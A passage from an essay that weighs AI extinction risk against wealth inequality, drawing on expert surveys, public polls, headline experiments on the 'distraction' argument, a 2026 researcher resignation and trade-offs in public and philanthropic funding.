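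Lazar and colleagues made a similar point about the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They wrote that history suggests the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that these executives were in the best position to do so. They feared that the regulations the executives proposed would further strengthen the leading companies. They warned against people who profit from bringing fire and also want "to be trusted as the firefighters". They added that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

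A company can partly answer that challenge by saying that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival might take its place. But every company can say this, including the least careful one, so it is a better argument for rules that bind all of them than for trusting any particular company.

Thompson had already noticed that a real danger can be useful to the people responsible for it. He thought the rulers of both superpowers had come to need a permanent war crisis because it justified their privileges and silenced dissent, but he still considered their missiles dangerous. Similarly, warnings about superintelligence may attract investors and impress politicians and still be true.

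Still, the firm's interest is a good reason not to take its word. If a company would call its technology world-changing whether or not this was true, its saying so is no evidence either way. Better evidence comes from experiments and from people who have nothing to gain by the claim. MIRI gives some of the most extreme warnings and wants to outlaw building superintelligence, so its motive can't be to promote that business. The founders of Mechanize, who called such warnings unfalsifiable, also have a business to protect, but that doesn't show they are wrong.

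People who profit from a danger can also use the needs of the poor to justify it. Chakrabarty notes that the Chinese and Indian governments justified new coal power stations by the number of people who needed to escape poverty, and that American coal companies were eager to supply the coal. An AI company could likewise cite the diseases it hopes to cure to argue against any delay. The need is real in both cases, but it doesn't follow that the public should accept the risk.

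O'Sullivan's criticism is much stronger against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable than against the claim that it would be dangerous, because calling it inevitable discourages people from trying to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares take the prospect of superintelligence far more seriously than O'Sullivan does, but all three could support a law against building it.

### Does more important mean first?

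Some of these critics do deny that AI is the more important problem. Lazar and colleagues accepted in 2023 that a rogue AI might wipe out humanity, but they weren't convinced that reducing this risk was a global priority. They thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate, while existing systems were already doing harm. They also doubted that a society that failed to handle present risks would handle future ones. Much of their case therefore rests on factual claims, and it is weaker if superintelligence is closer than they believed.

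The other objections are mostly about what should come first, and they don't depend on inequality being as large a problem as extinction. The factory owner's employees can admit that fifty lives matter more than their wages and still insist on being paid. Someone who opposes building superintelligence without consent may still think it is by far the most important issue in the world.

Few people think justice always comes first, either. Suppose a dam is about to burst above the factory and the owner needs the $200,000 today to repair it. Nearly everyone would let him use the wages. But he would still owe his employees the money, and it would be unfair to make them pay for the repair if his negligence had damaged the dam.

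How long the emergency lasts makes a difference. The employees could wait a week for their wages, but hardly the rest of their lives. If the danger from AI lasts five years, giving it priority over inequality might be a reasonable temporary sacrifice. If it lasts a century, the same policy would make several generations of poor people wait. Thompson faced this problem too. He wanted his allies to put their other differences second, partly because he thought the arrival of cruise missiles in 1983 might be a point of no return. But he could not ask Polish trade unionists to wait for their rights until the missiles had gone, and in a note to *Beyond the Cold War* (1981), written ten days after Poland's rulers had declared martial law, he said that peace and freedom must now "be seen as one cause".

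Climate diplomacy offers a way to act on a common danger without postponing justice. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every country has to help reduce emissions, but those that did most to cause the problem should do more. Applied to AI, the principle would mean that rules against dangerous systems bind everyone, while the companies that build the systems and the countries that profit most pay for inspections and safety research. A government that paid for the same work by cutting aid to the poor would be putting AI ahead of poverty, which justice doesn't require.

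## How do experts and the public rank the two, and do they compete for attention?

Governments could pay for AI safety without cutting aid to the poor, but critics doubt they would, because politicians, donors and voters can attend to only so many problems at once. Researchers have tested parts of this worry. In surveys, they have also asked experts and the public which dangers of AI they fear most, but have rarely asked them to compare AI with wealth inequality as it exists today.

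### A ranking by 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 dangers, in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For each danger in their own fields, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

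On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. They gave power centralization, which includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, an 18.0% chance. Assuming pragmatic measures, their estimates fell to 12% and 11%. With those measures, they also gave inequality and unemployment caused by AI an 11% chance, and misaligned AI a 9% chance.

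The grades are too coarse to show that experts think inequality is at least as serious as misaligned AI. The top grade, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion and also covered threats to humanity's existence. A 1% fall in American GDP would cost nearly $300 billion, so an expert who feared a costly recession and an expert who feared human extinction could both have put ten points in the top grade.

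The two thresholds don't match each other either. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, not a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", which also falls in the top grade, might be closer to 100 million deaths. They add that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave disasters that kill 800 million people a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definitions explains part of this gap, but specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

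Two other facts limit what we can conclude from the difference between 11% and 9%. Of the 272 experts, 125 reported expertise in misaligned AI and 66 in inequality, so the two figures come from different groups. The question also covered only harm that AI would cause by 2030, so experts had no reason to count poverty with other causes, or harm from a superintelligence they expected in 2035.

One question did let every expert choose from the whole list, asking which three dangers worried them most over the next five years. Power centralization was chosen by 23.5% and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%, a difference of four or five people. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8%. Specialists in AI risk don't treat concentrated power as a side issue, at least over five years.

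An earlier survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters how likely each of 18 scenarios was and how much damage it would do. The claim about AI depends on keeping those two questions separate. Both groups thought existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. Voters thought AI's risks in general were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, so their answers may not be typical. The results also don't show which kind of danger would do more harm in expectation.

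### What the public fears

About two thirds of Americans think there is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults (described in Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Of those polled, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Trump voters were only somewhat less worried than Harris voters, at 60% and 70%. Among all respondents, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development.

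"Moderate" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. By the earlier figures for people now alive, AI is a smaller problem than world inequality at 5% and a larger one at 40%. Two people who gave Politico the same answer might disagree about which problem is bigger.

Answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions extinction, which many people evidently take seriously when asked about it but don't think of first. Before the alarm of September 2026, 75% of 1,287 British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. But YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, found that only 18% said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society.

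Economic worries dominate when a survey question isn't about AI. In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked adults about the most important issues facing the UK. The cost of living came first with 88%, followed by the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). The ONS asked about AI separately, and the most common worries were fake news (81%) and the use of personal data without consent (77%).

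The 88% doesn't show that the public ranks inequality above AI. The question was about issues facing the country now, so someone who expects an AI catastrophe in ten years could reasonably leave AI out. The cost of living is also not the same as wealth inequality. A better poll would ask the same people how likely each problem was to harm them and how badly, and how they would divide an extra billion pounds between the two.

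Many people already fear AI for economic reasons. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over in April 2026 for *AI and the future of work* (2026). The college reported in *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact, six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, and half expected something worse than a normal recession. One in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest.

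### The charge in its 2023 form

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that fear of superintelligence has to push other issues aside. That charge became common in the spring and summer of 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed statements about extinction. *Big bang, low bar* discusses one example, a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

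That summer, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave one of the fuller versions of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can crowd out duller ones. If extinction by AI becomes a global priority, they argued, it will take attention and money from biased AI decisions and AI's effects on workers and privacy, and from problems outside AI such as climate change and pandemics.

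They also objected that rules designed to stop a rogue superintelligence may obstruct other aims, which would be a problem even if attention were unlimited. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might prevent one from escaping human control, but it might also protect a few companies from competition and make models harder for outsiders to inspect.

Richards and colleagues accept that research on existential risk should continue, and that talk of rogue AI can draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. They object to making it a priority, largely because they think extinction is extremely unlikely. They compare it with an asteroid strike, on which societies sensibly spend little. Anyone who calls extinction risk a distraction is already assuming that it matters less than the other problem. If the chance of extinction is as small as Richards and colleagues believe,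 nearly any attention it takes from workers is wasted. But at Irving's 50%, a parliament that spent the year on chatbot privacy and ignored extinction would have its priorities wrong.

Whether attention moves from one problem to the other is a separate, factual question. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why attention to one danger could either reduce or increase attention to another. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's dangers, 20 on superintelligence and 80 on present harms. If they never publish more than 100, raising the number on superintelligence to 50 leaves 50 on present harms. But if frightened readers want to know more about AI of every kind, the total might rise to 200. Even with 50 articles on superintelligence, there would then be 150 on present harms, almost double the original number. Coverage of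 present harms falls only if the total grows by less than coverage of superintelligence does.

This kind of spillover is much more likely between two worries about AI than between AI and wealth inequality in general. Someone who reads about extinction risk from AI may go on to read about biased hiring software because both involve AI. They have no similar reason to read about inheritance tax, unless they start to wonder who owns the AI companies.

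### What happened after the warnings

After the warnings of spring 2023, work on AI's present harms received more attention and money on most measures for the rest of the year, according to a review by Grunewald that Häggström cites.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. That was roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant to the group, which was $570,000 over five years. Prominent critics of AI companies also gained followers on social media faster than before.

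The results for Google searches were more mixed. In a simple statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about AI and copyright, but it had no clear effect on searches for most topics. At the British summit in November, three of the four discussions about risks concerned extreme ones. The organisers said governments already had other places to discuss issues such as bias.

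None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT raised interest and investment in AI, which led to more concern about extinction. ChatGPT probably raised interest in present harms too. If so, work on those harms might have grown even faster had nobody mentioned extinction, and Grunewald's figures can't rule that out.

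### Experiments with headlines

An experiment avoids this difficulty by deciding at random who hears the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

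Everyone then rated various outcomes. The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and didn't lower their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm. The immediate-harm rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. It rose by less in the third, where the increase could have been due to chance. In that third experiment, people rated every kind of outcome and consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

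One result does suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. Judging from its published p-value, the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

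The experiments measured people's opinions just after they read a few headlines. A year of frightening news might affect those opinions differently, and the experiments didn't measure effects on laws or budgets. They also covered only opinions about AI, so someone could worry just as much about biased algorithms as before and still lose interest in a wealth tax. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the findings count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

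The findings prompted Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic, to write publicly that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". In 2023 he, Lazar and Howard had questioned whether extinction was an urgent priority. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his explanation that he had given up the argument more than a year earlier, and thought it had failed for campaign groups as well as individuals. He thought the people worried about extinction and the people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, for example on Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

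### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In late 2025, talk of extinction still seemed to do little to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that such talk had failed to produce lasting campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

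Ten months later, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction that reached more people than any previous resignation from an AI company. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views within a week, according to Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post had about six million.

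Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the leading companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned against concentrated wealth for decades, was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown.

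Coxon's argument was hardly new, so something other than novelty must explain the response. Smith mentions the Navier–Stokes result and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which could have made powerful AI seem more real. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to data centres. Opinion had turned against them in February and March 2026, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity prices. If he is right, anger about a present harm, higher household bills, helped draw attention to a warning about extinction.

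Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike. A cascade also makes it hard to predict how long the public's interest will last.

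### Did people stop worrying about jobs?

Worry about work was growing before Coxon resigned. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of UK adults were worried about employment in 2026, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier. In June, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in the London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

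After he resigned, worry about AI grew in both the United States and Britain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain.

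We can't tell from these polls whether concern about jobs or inequality fell as fear of extinction rose. That would require polls that asked similar groups of people the same questions about jobs and inequality shortly before and after the resignation. Even on AI, comparable opinion data over many years are rare, according to Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics. The polls do show that fear about jobs was rising in the months before extinction became front-page news, so the two fears can at least exist together.

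### Where one problem does take from the other

A senator's working time is limited, even though public concern can grow. If Sanders and his staff spend a month on a superintelligence bill, they can't spend it on a wealth tax. The loss matters only if the tax had some chance of passing. It may also be partly temporary, because a senator who wins new supporters by opposing AI companies might later persuade some of them to support taxing the companies' owners.

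Public money is less scarce than a senator's time. Rich countries typically spend around a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, and much of that spending reduces inequality. A fifth of US GDP is nearly $6 trillion a year. The $100 billion that Jones thinks is easy to justify for AI safety would be less than 2% of that, so a government could afford it without abandoning the poor. But a finance minister who has promised not to raise taxes or borrow would have to take the money from other spending, and aid for people who can't vote is often easy to cut.

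Total spending on each problem is harder to give, because much of the money has more than one purpose. When a company trains its model to follow instructions more reliably, it is doing alignment research and also improving a product. A state pension narrows the gap between rich and poor, but its main purpose is to support people in old age.

For a private donor, the trade-off can be direct. If a foundation moves $10 million from bed nets to alignment research, about 2,500 people whom the nets would have saved will die, at the earlier figure of $4,000 per life. But if the $10 million comes from a software millionaire who would otherwise have bought a yacht, the poor lose nothing. How much AI safety takes from other causes therefore depends on what its donors would otherwise have done with the money, which can't be learned from the size of their grants. Other causes also attract new money.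 In November 2023, months after the warnings about extinction, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects on people.

The policies can also conflict, as Richards and colleagues feared. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that most measures against one danger of AI help with the others or do no harm, but makes an exception for the concentration of power. If a government licensed only three companies to train the most powerful models, inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch, but the companies' owners could become enormously rich because the law would shield them from competition. The government could avoid much of this by auctioning the licences every few years and paying the proceeds to citizens, much like the permit auctions in *AI 2040*, but it would have to write the safety law and the profit-sharing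 law together.
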